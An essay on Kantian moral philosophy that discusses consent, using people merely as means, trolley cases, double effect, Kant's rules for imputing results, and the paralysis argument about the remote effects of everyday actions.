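The test also implies that some behaviour that seems innocent is wrong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, Samuel Kerstein describes a man who has to lie to his sister-in-law because she would give away the surprise party he is planning for his wife. He also describes lost hikers who secretly follow an experienced walker down a mountain because they are too embarrassed to admit that they need him. Their secrecy prevents him from choosing whether to guide them, but it is hard to believe that they wrong him.

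Violence is a more serious problem for the test, because people can often consent to it even if they have not. Pauline Kleingeld, in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, considers a surgeon who kills a healthy person and gives his organs to five patients. A very altruistic person could agree to this and the surgeon could still carry out her plan, so the action does not make consent impossible. A heroic man on a footbridge could likewise agree to be pushed over the railing.

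Korsgaard could answer that people cannot consent if they get no chance to, and that a man shoved from behind gets none. But the workman on the side track gets no chance either, so if lack of opportunity is enough, the bystander also uses him merely as a means. O'Neill could say that the workman has no part in the bystander's plan. That seems right, but then the difference between the two cases is whether the victim has a part in the plan, not whether he could consent. Kleingeld adds that O'Neill elsewhere applies the consent test to anyone an action affects. Someone who leaves a man to drown, on the principle of never helping anybody, would then be using him even though he serves no purpose of hers.

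### Sharing an end

On Kerstein's definition, an agent uses another person when she does something to him to achieve an end and intends his presence or participation to contribute to that end. Suppose an usher at a concert pushes a spectator aside to reach a child who is slipping through the balcony railing. She does something to the spectator in order to save the child, but she does not use him, because he is only in her way. By this definition, the person on the footbridge uses the heavy man, while the bystander does not use the workman.

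To explain when someone uses another person *merely* as a means, Kerstein explores Kant's remark about sharing ends. A patient cannot share a surgeon's end of obtaining his heart and lungs if he intends to attend his daughter's wedding and would not give that up even if he knew how many lives his organs would save. Kant thought it irrational to pursue two ends when pursuing one makes the other unattainable. The relevant end is the surgeon's immediate one, since the patient might well share the wider aim of saving lives. The sister-in-law can share the end of keeping the party secret, which Kerstein suggests may be why lying to her seems innocent.

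The heavy man presumably has plans for next week, so he cannot share the end of using his body to stop the trolley. The idea explains Footbridge well, but it has trouble with competition. Two tennis players who both want to finish the year as number one cannot share each other's end, and each needs the other to play. Yet neither wrongs the other by winning fairly. The shop case from the pancake example does not raise this problem, because two people who want the last carton of milk do not use each other to get it.

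Kerstein also departs from Kant by holding that other moral reasons can outweigh the prohibition. If using one person were the only way to save a million people from a nuclear explosion, it might be permissible. On this view, someone on the bridge has a strong reason not to push the heavy man, because pushing him would be using him, but we need a further argument to show that saving five lives does not outweigh that reason.

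### Treating someone as a tool

Derek Parfit (2002) distinguished two things Kant might mean by saying that the lender cannot possibly consent. One is that the borrower gives him no chance to refuse, as O'Neill and Korsgaard think. The other is that the lender could not *rationally* agree. Parfit preferred the second reading, and in *On What Matters* (2011) he developed it into a principle separate from the ban on treating people merely as means.

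Parfit takes the word "merely" literally. He thinks we treat someone merely as a means if we use her and also regard her as a tool, ignoring her well-being and her moral claims. Whether we do this depends on our attitude. He imagines a gangster who sees the woman selling him coffee as only a way of getting coffee, and who would rob her if he stood to gain, but who pays and leaves. In Parfit's sense, the gangster treats her merely as a means without doing anything wrong.

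Suppose a bystander opens a trapdoor under a pedestrian on a bridge, so that he falls in front of a train, because this is the only way to save five people from it. She uses him but does not regard him as a mere tool, since she is deeply sorry for him and would have fallen in his place if that had worked. Parfit also thinks the pedestrian could rationally agree to fall, because saving five lives is a good enough reason, although he would also have good enough reason to refuse.

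Kleingeld objects that Kant never permits killing or theft on the ground that the victim could rationally have agreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that a surgeon might pass Parfit's test while her patient begs for his life. Parfit can still condemn the surgeon for other reasons, such as the harm she does. But his account of "merely as a means" describes how agents regard people, and we can't use it to decide who has a complaint, since the woman selling coffee has none.

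Parfit also challenges the view that using a person matters in itself. He imagines that an earthquake has trapped two people, White and Grey. In one version, a rescuer can save either White's life or Grey's leg, and he saves White's life. In the other, he saves White's life by using Grey's body as a shield, which destroys her leg. Parfit suggests that, unless we assume it is wrong to use her, Grey has no strong reason to care which way she loses her leg. She could reply that someone else decides what her body is for only in the second version. But the rescuer also causes her injury in that version, whereas in the first he only fails to prevent it, so she might object to the second even if use did not matter.

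### Kleingeld's account

Kleingeld's own account concerns the consent people actually give. On this account, an agent uses someone merely as a means if she uses him for one of her ends without making this conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on his genuine consent to that use. It is not enough that he happens to agree. Kleingeld imagines a genocidal dictator who performs dangerous medical experiments on her victims. One of them is a utilitarian who is glad to help medical science. The dictator would have used him whatever he said, so she uses him merely as a means, as she does the others.

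For Kleingeld, whether an agent uses someone depends on the agent's own reasoning. A woman at a music festival sits down in the dark on what she takes to be a large bag, but it is a man who has drunk himself into a coma. On Kleingeld's account, she is not using him, because he plays no part in her reasoning, though an observer might say that she is using him as a seat.

*A Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem* (Kleingeld 2020) applies this account to Thomson's cases. None of the people about to die has agreed to be used, so whether an agent uses one of them merely as a means depends only on whether she uses him to save the others.

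The bystander wants more people rather than fewer to survive. She believes that five people will die if she does nothing and that one workman will die if she pulls the switch, so she pulls it. She knows that this will kill him, but neither his death nor his presence helps her save anyone. If he could get off the track in time, her plan would go even better.

The person on the bridge also wants more people to survive, but she intends to save them by putting the heavy man's body in front of the trolley. Kleingeld points out that she sees her choice as one between one life and five only because he could stop the trolley. If he were thin, or if she could not move him, she would not consider pushing him. If a thin man stood next to him, she would still need to push only the heavy one. Anyone who pushes him to save the five therefore uses him. Kleingeld infers that pushing him is impermissible,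 on the Kantian assumption that nobody may use a person merely as a means.

### The loop

Thomson rejected explanations of this kind because of a case called *Loop*. It is like Bystander, except that the side track curves round and rejoins the main track, and the one workman is heavy enough to stop the trolley. If he were not there, the trolley would go round the loop and kill the five anyway. Turning the trolley therefore saves them only because it hits him. Thomson still thought the bystander may turn it, since it is hard to see how some extra track beyond the workman could make a great moral difference. But if the bystander may use the workman in Loop, then using the man on the bridge cannot be what makes it wrong to push him off.

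Kerstein accepts that turning the trolley in Loop uses the heavy man whose body stops it, and concludes that turning it is wrong. Kleingeld thinks that whether the agent uses him depends on how she reasons, and imagines two people at the switch, Tili and Manuela. Tili is willing to use others without their consent to save more lives, and turns the trolley so that the heavy man will stop it. She would also push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley. Manuela would not, because her principle is to save more lives only if she can do so without using anybody in that way. In Loop, she turns the trolley because five people will die if she doesn't and one will die if she does. Kleingeld holds that Tili uses the heavy man but Manuela does not.

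Manuela's reasoning seems to leave something out. If asked why she expected the five to survive, she would have to say that the heavy man will stop the trolley, since the side track does not lead away from them. Kleingeld replies that this is only a prediction, which Manuela could have made before she noticed the five. But she turns the trolley because the prediction means that they will survive. An agent on the footbridge could similarly claim to be relying on a prediction about where the trolley will stop if she pushes the man. Kleingeld can answer that the agent on the bridge has to pick the man out for his weight, whereas Manuela only has to choose a track. This difference is real, but Manuela still cannot save the five unless the man stops the trolley.

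Kantians may not need to defend Manuela. In *Kantian Trolleyology*, Kahn examines six Kantian approaches to the trolley problem, including Kleingeld's and Kerstein's, and finds significant difficulties in each. But Kahn also doubts that many philosophers accept Thomson's argument from Loop. A Kantian who agrees with Kerstein about Loop can still use Kleingeld's argument about the other two cases.

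### Killed but not used

Kleingeld is clear that even if that argument succeeds, it does not show that the bystander may turn the trolley or that the workman has no complaint. The Formula of Humanity also requires us to treat people as ends, and someone can fail to do that without using anybody. The trolley also destroys the workman's body, and a driver who texts at the wheel can wrong a pedestrian without using him.

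If everybody could agree in advance to let bystanders turn trolleys, since each person is more likely to be among the five than to be the one, then they could also agree to let people push heavy men off bridges for the same reason. Kleingeld suspects that the bystander may turn the trolley but leaves the matter open.

In *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* (2024), Kleingeld considers a mine whose chemical waste poisons a neighbour's well. If the mine's owner deliberately uses the neighbour's property as a dump, he uses her merely as a means. If he just doesn't care where the waste goes, he does not use her, even though the water is equally poisonous. Kleingeld thinks the indifferent owner still violates the Formula of Humanity, because he fails to promote the neighbour's humanity as an end. Driving recklessly for fun is also strictly wrong, even though the driver uses nobody.

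This puts the indifferent mine owner in the same category as someone who never helps people in need. Kant thought that nobody may enforce the duty to help others, but the neighbour can surely take the mine owner to court. To explain why, a Kantian has to say what the owner owed this particular neighbour, because the fact that he acted on a bad principle does not explain it.

It is also unclear whether the formula covers her. Kleingeld emphasizes that Kant wrote "use" where many English translations have "treat". *The Use of the Formula of Humanity* objects that, by the same reasoning, the part about ends would apply only to people we use, so the formula would give us no positive duties to anyone else. It would then not cover the workman or the indifferent owner's neighbour. Kleingeld answers that only the last clause, about using people merely as means, is limited in this way.

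Theft raises the opposite difficulty, because the person who took the neighbour's milk seems not to have used the neighbour. Melissa Seymour Fahmy raises an objection of this kind in *Never Merely as a Means* (2022). Kleingeld replies that a thief uses the owner by using what belongs to her, whether he takes her bag or her kidney. This gives the right verdict, but we have to know that the milk is hers before we can say that he used her, so Kleingeld, like Ripstein, has to explain how things come to belong to people. Fahmy proposes that someone uses another person merely as a means if the use violates a duty he owes her. That may well be true, but it doesn't help us find out what he owes her.

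People can also use others without asking and do them no wrong. Suppose a woman in a park moves her chair so that a stranger blocks the sun from her eyes. She uses his body as a sunshade and does not care whether he agrees, but he has little reason to complain. A Kantian could point out that she doesn't take control of his body, but if that explains why she does him no wrong, then whether she wrongs him depends on control rather than on use itself.

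### Double effect and Quinn's version of it

The doctrine of double effect deals more fully with people whom an action harms without using them. Catholic theologians developed it from Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. In its usual form, it permits an action with a bad effect if the action is not wrong in itself, the agent does not intend the bad effect as an end or as a means, and the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one. Suppose one pilot bombs civilians to frighten their government into surrendering, and another bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill as many civilians nearby. The doctrine forbids the first bombing and permits the second only if destroying the factory is important enough to justify the deaths.

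The doctrine of double effect does not explain why it should matter so much whether an agent intends a harm. Warren Quinn offered a Kantian explanation in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989), based on the role that victims play in an agent's plan. In what he calls *direct* agency, the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement will serve his purpose, and they are harmed as a result. In *indirect* agency, people are also harmed, but either the agent does not involve them in this way or the harm does not come from the involvement he intends.

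Quinn illustrates the difference with two groups of doctors who face a new and deadly disease. One group is short of supplies and treats only the patients who are easiest to cure. The other leaves the difficult cases untreated to learn how the disease develops. In both cases, the difficult patients die because the doctors withhold treatment, which makes the comparison cleaner than Parfit's story about White and Grey. The second group seems to act much worse, and Quinn explains this by the fact that those doctors have a use for the patients they leave untreated.

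Quinn objects most strongly to *opportunistic* agency, in which the agent benefits from the victim's presence. The doctors who study untreated patients are opportunistic, as is anyone who pushes the heavy man off the footbridge. In *eliminative* agency, the victim is an obstacle that the agent wants to remove. Shooting an attacker in self-defence is eliminative, because the shooter would have been better off if the attacker had never come. Quinn thinks that eliminative agency is easier to justify, but it is still direct, because the agent's plan involves the victim.

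Quinn's Kantian idea is that people are not there to serve each other's purposes. Someone who harms others directly treats them as material available for his plans. The second pilot does not treat the civilians this way, though he may give their lives too little weight, and they can complain about that. Quinn concludes that people have a stronger right against direct harm than against indirect harm, so direct harm takes more to justify. He does not conclude that direct harm is always wrong or that indirect harm is always permissible. He therefore ranks two kinds of complaint, but he doesn't say exactly when someone who suffers indirect harm has one.

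### The closeness problem

Critics of double effect object that agents can describe almost any harm as unintended. Foot imagined cave explorers whose only way out is blocked by a fat man stuck in the entrance. The water is rising, and they have a stick of dynamite. They could claim that they intended only to blow him into small pieces, and that his death was an unfortunate side effect. Foot thought this was ridiculous, because blowing someone to pieces is too close to killing him. But nobody has found it easy to say how close a harm must be to what an agent intends before it counts as intended too. Bennett pointed out that the pilot who bombs civilians needs their government to believe they are dead until the war is over, but does not strictly need them to be dead.

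Footbridge raises the same problem. The person who pushes the heavy man needs his body to stop the trolley, but she doesn't need him to die and would be glad if he survived. If double effect rules out only intended deaths, it does not seem to condemn her.

One reply is that people cannot change what they intend by redescribing it. O'Neill says the Formula of Humanity applies to the agent's real intention, not to "some prettified version", and gives the example of a couple who use no contraception but insist they never meant to have more children. This is a good answer to the cave explorers. But O'Neill's reason is that someone with a sincere intention cannot ignore the normal and predictable results of the action. The workman's death is a predictable result of pulling the switch. If that is enough to make it intended, the bystander intends to kill him, and the distinction between intended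 and foreseen effects disappears.

Quinn has a better reply. On his account, it is enough that the pilot who bombs civilians intends to involve them in an explosion because that will serve his purpose, and that this kills them, even if he does not intend their deaths. The person on the bridge plainly intends to put the heavy man in the trolley's path, whatever she hopes will happen to him there. Kleingeld's account has the same advantage, because its verdict depends on whether the agent used the man, not on whether she wanted him dead.

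This reduces the problem but does not remove it. Some versions of Footbridge replace the heavy man with a thin man wearing a very heavy backpack. Kleingeld says that if the agent cannot throw the backpack over without him, pushing the backpack counts as pushing him. But suppose the agent can stop the trolley by pushing her own heavy trunk off the bridge, and a stranger whose coat is caught in its strap will fall with it. The trunk would stop the trolley just as well without him. Since neither his body nor his property contributes anything, it is hard to see how she uses him. Many people would still think that pushing the trunk is much more like pushing the heavy man than like pulling a switch. If so, use cannot fully explain what is wrong in Footbridge.

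### Does intention affect what is permissible?

Thomson had a more general objection to double effect. In *Self-Defense* (1991), she imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory next to a children's hospital. She thought it would be very odd to tell him that the answer depends on what he would intend. He wants to know about the factory, the children and the war, and he can't learn about them by examining his own mind.

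T. M. Scanlon developed this objection in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He argued that double effect seems plausible because we confuse using a moral principle to decide what to do with using it to judge how well someone decided. An agent's intentions show which reasons she responded to, and they can affect what her action means to other people. But whether the action is permissible usually depends on the reasons for and against it, not on which of them moved her. Scanlon can still condemn bombing civilians to frighten their government, because in his view the military benefits of destroying a factory can sometimes justify killing people nearby, but the benefits of terror cannot.

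Scanlon's view implies that some people who try to wrong others only reveal a bad attitude. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a salesman threatens to tell everyone at work that his office manager is a lesbian unless she gives him the latest sales leads. Nearly everyone already knows, and company policy entitles him to the leads. She takes the threat as a bad joke and gives him the leads. Some philosophers think he wrongs her without harming her. Scanlon's followers can say that the threat reveals his bad attitude but doesn't deprive her of anything he owed her.

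Defenders of double effect can reply that intentions affect what people do later. If the civilians take shelter, a pilot who wants to terrorize them will look for them, while one who wants to destroy the factory will not. Scanlon accepts this, but it shows only that intention is a sign of later wrongs, not that dropping the same bomb on the same target is permissible for one pilot and impermissible for the other.

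Parfit (2017) made a similar point against Kant, arguing that whether an act is contrary to duty cannot depend on the policy behind it, because an egoist who saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward does nothing contrary to duty. Kleingeld agrees that such an act is not contrary to duty. Kant's own example is a shopkeeper who charges children the right price only because it is good for business. His pricing is in accordance with duty, although his principle is not. Kleingeld says the same of a man who roams the parks looking for unconscious joggers to resuscitate so that he can become famous. He uses the jogger he saves merely as a means, but saving her life is still permissible.

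Kleingeld therefore connects use to permissibility indirectly. Nobody may perform an action that requires using someone merely as a means, such as pushing the heavy man. If people can perform an action without using anyone, as Kleingeld thinks Manuela does in Loop, then it may be permissible, even for Tili. This avoids Thomson's objection, because we can advise someone on the bridge not to push without asking what she intends. But it also means that the heavy man in Loop has no more reason to complain about Tili's act than about Manuela's, since both turn the same trolley into him, though he might think worse of Tili.

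Kant held that right concerns people's outward conduct, so this result suits an account of when one person wrongs another. It also limits what the test can show. For organ theft, false promises and Footbridge, the test explains why the victim can complain even if the results are good overall, since these things cannot be done without using him. It does not settle whether the workman in Bystander has a complaint, because showing that the bystander did not use him rules out only one way of wronging him. Wright turns to public law for such cases. Suppose the workman survives but loses a leg. Even if the bystander would have been happier had he not been there, that does not settle whether his injury is her doing or the fault of whoever let the trolley run away, or whether she was entitled to choose him.

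## Which remote effects belong to the agent

A bystander who pulls a switch can see where the trolley will go, but most effects of an action come later, often through accidents and other people's decisions, and the agent may never learn of them. Kant gave a few short rules in *The Metaphysics of Morals* for deciding which of these effects to impute to the agent.

The rules may surprise readers who associate Kant with the view that results don't matter. In the *Groundwork*, he wrote that a good will that achieves nothing would still shine like a jewel (4:394). Hartman, in *Kant Does Not Deny Resultant Moral Luck*, argues that this passage is about what makes a will good and leaves open what people are responsible for.

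### Kant's rules

Kant first compares an action with what the law requires (6:227). Someone who does exactly what the law requires does what is *owed*, someone who does less acts wrongfully, and someone who does more than anyone could compel her to do acts *meritoriously*. He then says which results belong to the agent (6:228).

| Action | Kant's example | Good results | Bad results |
|---|---|---|---|
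| Owed | Paying a debt | Not imputable | Not imputable |
| Wrongful | Paying a debt late | Not imputable | Imputable |
| Meritorious | Paying someone in advance | Imputable | Not imputable |

The examples come from students' notes on Kant's lectures. If a debtor pays what he owes and the creditor makes a fortune with the money, the debtor gets no credit for it. If he pays before he has to, the fortune counts as his merit. If he pays late and this bankrupts the creditor, he must answer for the bankruptcy. Kant does not say outright whether the good results of wrongful actions or the bad results of meritorious ones are imputable, and the table follows Hartman in treating neither as imputable. Kant adds that the results of omitting a meritorious action are not imputable. So if a rich man declines to rescue a friend's business, its collapse is not imputable to him.

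The rules do not cover most everyday actions. Buying a carton of milk, for example, is not required, wrong or meritorious. Kant recognized that such actions exist, but he did not say who is responsible for their results.

### The liar and the servant

In his essay on lying, Kant applies the rules to the householder whose friend is hiding from a murderer. Suppose the householder lies that his friend has gone out, but the friend has in fact slipped out unnoticed, and the murderer meets him in the street and kills him. Kant says that a court could rightly prosecute the householder as the author of the death, and that the householder must answer for the consequences of his lie "however unforeseen they may have been" (8:427). If the householder had told the truth, neighbours might have caught the murderer while he was searching the house.

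Kant treats a death that follows from a truthful answer as an accident, even if the householder could see it coming, but he imputes a death to the liar even if nobody could have seen it coming. Imputation depends only on whether the householder had already broken a duty.

Kant gives a more ordinary example in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (6:431). A master tells his servant to say "not at home" if a certain man calls. The servant does so, and the master slips away and commits a serious crime, which the guard sent to arrest him would otherwise have prevented. Kant holds that the servant is guilty too. Hartman thinks the servant plausibly had no idea what his master was planning.

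The servant's lie, as Kant describes it, violates a duty to himself. It is not obvious that the servant also violated a duty to the victim of the crime, so a result may be imputable to someone who has not wronged the person it harms. The householder's case is harder to fit into Kant's theory, because Kant wants a court to punish the householder. Kant also says that a mere untruth is not a lie in the legal sense, so it is hard to see what legal wrong the court could base the punishment on.

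### Too much and too little

Andrews Reath, a Kant scholar, explains the rules by asking on whose authority a person acts. As Hartman reports the view, someone who does what she owes acts on the authority of morality, so she isn't responsible for what follows, whether or not she could have foreseen it. Someone who acts wrongfully, or who does more than she has to, acts on her own authority and is responsible for the results, but only for those that match the moral character of her action. A wrongdoer is therefore blamed for bad results but gets no credit for good ones.

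If a statute requires a clerk to issue a licence and the holder later misuses it, the clerk can say something similar, but she can also refer the injured person to the legislature. The truthful householder has nobody to refer his friend's widow to, since no official is answerable for what morality requires. Kant also thought that people give the moral law to themselves, which makes it less clear how acting under its authority differs from acting on one's own authority.

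Reath and the moral philosopher Thomas Hill both take Kant to hold wrongdoers responsible for results that they could not have foreseen. The lecture notes support this reading. In one passage Kant says that the effects of a free action can be imputed to the agent however remote they are. On this view, people seem to be responsible for far too much. Suppose a debtor pays a day late, so the creditor walks to the bank on Tuesday instead of Monday, and a falling roof tile kills her on the way. On Kant's rules, the debtor would be the author of her death.

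Hartman suggests a limit that Kant could have accepted. Kant already matches results to actions by holding wrongdoers responsible only for bad results. He could also have limited their responsibility to the kinds of harm that the action foreseeably risked. Paying a debt late risks bankrupting the creditor, but not her being killed by a falling roof tile. This limit seems right, and it resembles Cardozo's reasoning about the fireworks on the railway platform.

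A defender of Kant might instead separate what people answer for from how much blame they deserve. If two drivers are equally reckless but only one hits and kills a pedestrian, perhaps that driver answers for a death and the other does not, although both deserve the same blame. Hartman finds too little in Kant's writings to tell whether Kant would have accepted this distinction. It would not help much with the case of the liar, since Kant says the liar must be penalized for the consequences.

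Under the other half of Kant's rules, people who do their duty cannot be to blame for the harm that results, however foreseeable it was. The philosopher Friderik Klampfer calls this the Duty-Absolves thesis and rejects it as counter-intuitive and without a firm theoretical basis. Suppose a woman owes her neighbour £200, and he tells her that he will use it to buy a gun and shoot his brother. If she pays on the agreed day, the brother's death is not imputable to her under Kant's rules.

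Most people would say that she had no duty to pay him that day. If duties depend partly on foreseeable results in this way, the rule is much more plausible, because someone who has worked out her duty has already taken those results into account. Kant could not say the same about the householder without giving up his view that the duty of truthfulness has no exceptions. The objection is therefore mainly to Kant's list of duties. The rule also leaves people free to do more than their duty, so the householder could answer the murderer truthfully and then shout a warning up the stairs.

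### Results that pass through someone else's choice

In Kant's two stories, the murderer decides to kill and the master decides to break the law, but Kant still imputes the results to the liar and the servant. For him, an agent can be responsible for effects that come about through another person's free choice.

If each of us is in charge of only her own will, what a murderer does seems to be his own affair. Quinn suggested that the stricter standard for doing harm might not apply to harms that are remote from what we do and more directly traceable to somebody else's wrongdoing. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) reply with the case of an arms trader. A brutal dictator wants to buy weapons from the trader, who knows that she will use them to murder civilians. If he refuses, a less scrupulous competitor will sell them to her. Most people think he should refuse, although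 the dictator's choice comes between the sale and the deaths. MacAskill and Mogensen accept that it sounds wrong to say that the trader killed anyone, but they think this is only a point about how we use the word "kill".

Whether the trader foresees the dictator's choice clearly matters. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife to a customer he has no reason to suspect is not responsible if the customer stabs someone with it, but the shopkeeper might be if the customer had asked which knife was best for killing someone.

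Foreseeing an effect cannot be enough to make it imputable to the agent, however. Suppose a woman's jealous colleague swears to burn down the office if she accepts a promotion, and she believes him. She accepts, and he does it. If the fire were imputable to her because she had foreseen his choice, anyone could control what she was allowed to do by threatening something terrible. Her colleague would then have an authority over her that her innate right denies him. Perhaps she should have called the police, but the fire is imputable to him and not to her.

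The trader gives the dictator the weapons she kills with, whereas the promotion only gives the arsonist a reason to be angry. So a Kantian could say that people share responsibility for another person's wrong if they knowingly supply what he needs to commit it, but not if they merely give him an occasion for it. This would reverse both of Kant's verdicts about the householder, though few readers would mind. If the householder tells the truth, he knowingly gives the murderer the information he needs. If he lies, he gives the murderer nothing useful, and his friend's death is bad luck.

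### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen use the arms trader to defend a much larger argument, which they published in 2021 as *The Paralysis Argument*. Other philosophers had already objected to consequentialism, the view that only results make actions right or wrong, on the ground that nobody can know most of the results. MacAskill and Mogensen think that ignorance causes even more trouble for people who hold that doing harm is especially hard to justify. Slightly simplified, their premises are:

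1. Almost any action changes a vast number of later events, including who is born and who dies, and people have no more reason to expect good from these changes than harm.
2. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing equal harm.
3. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to confer equal benefits.
4. People have no more reason to confer a benefit themselves than to let it come about.
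5. When people do not know what will happen, they should weigh each possible outcome by its probability.
6. Someone who stays still mostly just allows whatever happens next.

They conclude that people should do as little as possible.

MacAskill and Mogensen support the first premise with the example of driving to the supermarket to buy milk. The car slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of some 200 million sperm fertilizes the egg, and so which child is born. That child will delay other people in turn, and the changes multiply with each generation. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in every thousand accidents are fatal. Some of the people who exist because of the drive will therefore kill someone on the road, while others will take the place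 of people who would have done so. A single trip may not change any conception. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an action probably changes one once it has slightly altered 700,000 days of people's lives, but they need only a significant risk.

The second premise is the familiar view that killing is worse than letting die. The third is needed for cases such as one of Foot's, in which a man driving to save five people from the tide can reach them in time only by running over someone on the path. Most people think he must not do it. If he did, he would actively save the five as well as actively kill the one, so the second premise does not explain why it would be wrong.

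The fourth premise rules out a parallel bonus for doing good that would cancel the penalty for doing harm. Suppose you have the only vial of a drug, and you can either use it to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five people you can't reach. You should clearly hand it over, which would be hard to explain if saving people yourself counted for much more than letting others save them.

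Suppose that causing a death counts three times as heavily as allowing one, and that saving a life counts the same as letting someone else save it. A drive that is equally likely to cause a death or save a life has an expected value of ½(−3) + ½(+1) = −1. Staying at home, with equal chances of allowing a death or allowing a rescue, has an expected value of ½(−1) + ½(+1) = 0. If the drive affects a thousand lives in this way, its expected value is −1,000, which outweighs the benefit of getting milk.

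MacAskill and Mogensen compare driving to the supermarket to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. A roll below the average saves a life, any other roll kills someone, and you get a dollar for rolling. They argue that if it is wrong to roll the dice, it is wrong to make the drive. The same argument would apply to saving a drowning child, because the child's whole life would have remote effects of the same kind. Even retreating to a bomb shelter in Utah would have such effects, because you would have to travel there.

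### Ways out

MacAskill and Mogensen think this conclusion is absurd and gives us excellent grounds for giving up the second and third premises together, unless something else has gone wrong. They consider five objections besides the appeal to other people's choices.

James Lenman, who raised the problem for consequentialists, thinks people should ordinarily ignore consequences they cannot foresee. But it is hard to say what "foresee" means here. If it meant being certain, reckless driving would be permissible. It also cannot mean that the probability is above some fixed threshold. Suppose pressing a button has a chance just below the threshold of killing one person. If you learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people instead, you should reconsider pressing it.

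Fiona Woollard holds that someone does harm only if every link between their behaviour and the harm is of the right kind, roughly a fact about what happened rather than what failed to happen. A chain lasting centuries probably contains at least one link of the wrong kind, in which case the agent would not count as doing the harm at its end. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the example of a magician's box containing millions of unknown mechanisms. If you press the button on top, a person in the front row will die. You would plainly be killing him, however little you knew about how the box worked.

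Another objection assumes that an action harms someone only if she would otherwise have been better off. On this view, an action cannot harm people who would not have existed without it, and eventually that will include everyone it affects. However, this will take hundreds or thousands of years, and in the meantime people who exist only because of the action will run over others who would have existed anyway.

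Staying still may also not always count as merely allowing things to happen. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until he suffocates, you have killed him. MacAskill and Mogensen are not completely sure what to say about such cases, but they think they are unusual. They also think that if the argument does not require stillness, it probably requires something nearly as bad, such as never making plans.

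The remaining objection is that the drive can be justified to everyone in advance, because for all anyone can tell, it is as likely to help any given person as to harm her, and the driver gets her milk. The reply uses a case from Frances Kamm in which a town considers buying an ambulance with an onboard computer that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of patients inside. The ambulance would give everyone in the town a better chance of survival, but buying it still seems wrong.

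MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to solve the problem of remote harms by changing what people aim at. Someone who works to prevent a catastrophic pandemic may improve the whole future, which gives her a reason to act as weighty as the remote harms. But this permits only actions with such an aim, so a person would have to devote her entire life to future generations. Non-consequentialists could then no longer object, as they often do, that consequentialism demands too much.

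### Unruh's reply

Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, considers two more modest answers and finds neither sufficient. One is that people do harm only if the harm is foreseeable or follows directly from what they do. This explains why a woman whose son grows up to be a poisoner has not poisoned anyone. But a driver can foresee that her trip will lead to some deaths, even if she cannot tell whose. Similarly, someone has a strong reason not to tip a chemical into a well even if she knows only that it will one day turn poisonous. The other answer is that people may impose small risks, because they could hardly use their own bodies and belongings otherwise. This permits cooking on a gas stove, but the chance that a drive will eventually cause deaths is not small.

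Unruh's own solution, which she explores in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), is that when an action does not increase anyone's risk in advance, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. If Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, she endangers the drivers below. Suppose instead that she finds a rock already there and swaps it for an identical one, which is just as likely to fall but will probably fall at a different moment. If the new rock kills someone, Ann will have caused the death of a person who might otherwise have lived, but she did not make anybody's death more likely. Unruh thinks an ordinary drive is like swapping the rocks, since for any remote harm to any future person, the drive is as likely to prevent it as to cause it.

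We might have good reason to blame Ann for swapping the rock, since it seems she should simply take it away. Unruh also gives a case without this distraction. An officer is distributing a vaccine during an outbreak, and a few vials are contaminated. She uses a second storeroom because it has just as many contaminated vials but requires less paperwork. As a result, different people will almost certainly fall ill. Her choice still seems permissible, although it only saves her some trouble.

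The ambulance seems to be a counterexample, because buying it also leaves nobody worse off in advance. Unruh replies that the town would be raising people's risk of being run over by an ambulance and compensating them by lowering their risk of dying from lack of treatment, whereas the drive makes no particular kind of harm more likely. A company that sold a product that caused one cancer and prevented another would likewise be doing harm, even if its customers lived just as long on average.

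The same reply works for the enchanted dice. Rolling them introduces a way of dying that nobody faced while the dice lay in the box, so it can be wrong to roll them and permissible to drive. However, the reply depends on how finely we distinguish kinds of harm. Someone who counted all road deaths as one kind would have no objection to the ambulance. Unruh needs the finer distinctions, and they are easier to defend for the drive, because nobody knows enough to name a kind of harm that the drive makes more likely.

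Unruh imagines that Cora's drive leads to the early death of a man, Dave, two hundred years later. One could object that Cora will have killed someone, whatever the odds looked like beforehand. Unruh answers that what we know in advance determines what people may do, while what actually happens can determine whom they should compensate. This division is reasonable, although Cora will have died long before she could compensate anyone for Dave's death.

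### Whether Cora affects Dave's means

Kantians who distinguish a person's means from her circumstances can object to the second and third premises as they stand. On their view, the new schoolmaster in Gloucester needed no special justification for harming his rivals, because he did not use or damage their means. So they have to ask whether Cora uses or damages Dave's means.

When Cora delays some strangers at a junction, she changes only their circumstances, and what happens next depends on what they and their descendants do with their own bodies and cars. But if a car kills Dave, someone or something has destroyed his means, not just changed his circumstances. The distinction between means and circumstances does not settle whether Cora did this. It also does not distinguish her from the arms trader, who never touches the civilians either. To distinguish them, we need to add that the trader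 knowingly supplies the weapons, while Cora supplies nothing that anyone uses against Dave.

This is still not quite enough, because remote harms need not involve wrongdoing. A careful driver who exists because of Cora may skid on ice and hit Dave. Kantians can apply the same condition they apply to ordinary accidents, that damage wrongs someone only if it exceeds what everyone could impose on everyone. Whenever we leave the house, we all expose later people to the same unknowable mixture of dangers and rescues. If Dave had a right against this, neither he nor Cora could have left the house without permission from everyone who came after them.

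Dave cannot impose risks on Cora, who died long before he was born. The condition must therefore compare what each generation imposes on later ones, which is a natural extension of the original idea. It still rules out burying a drum of poison that will leak in two hundred years, since no generation could accept every earlier generation doing this.

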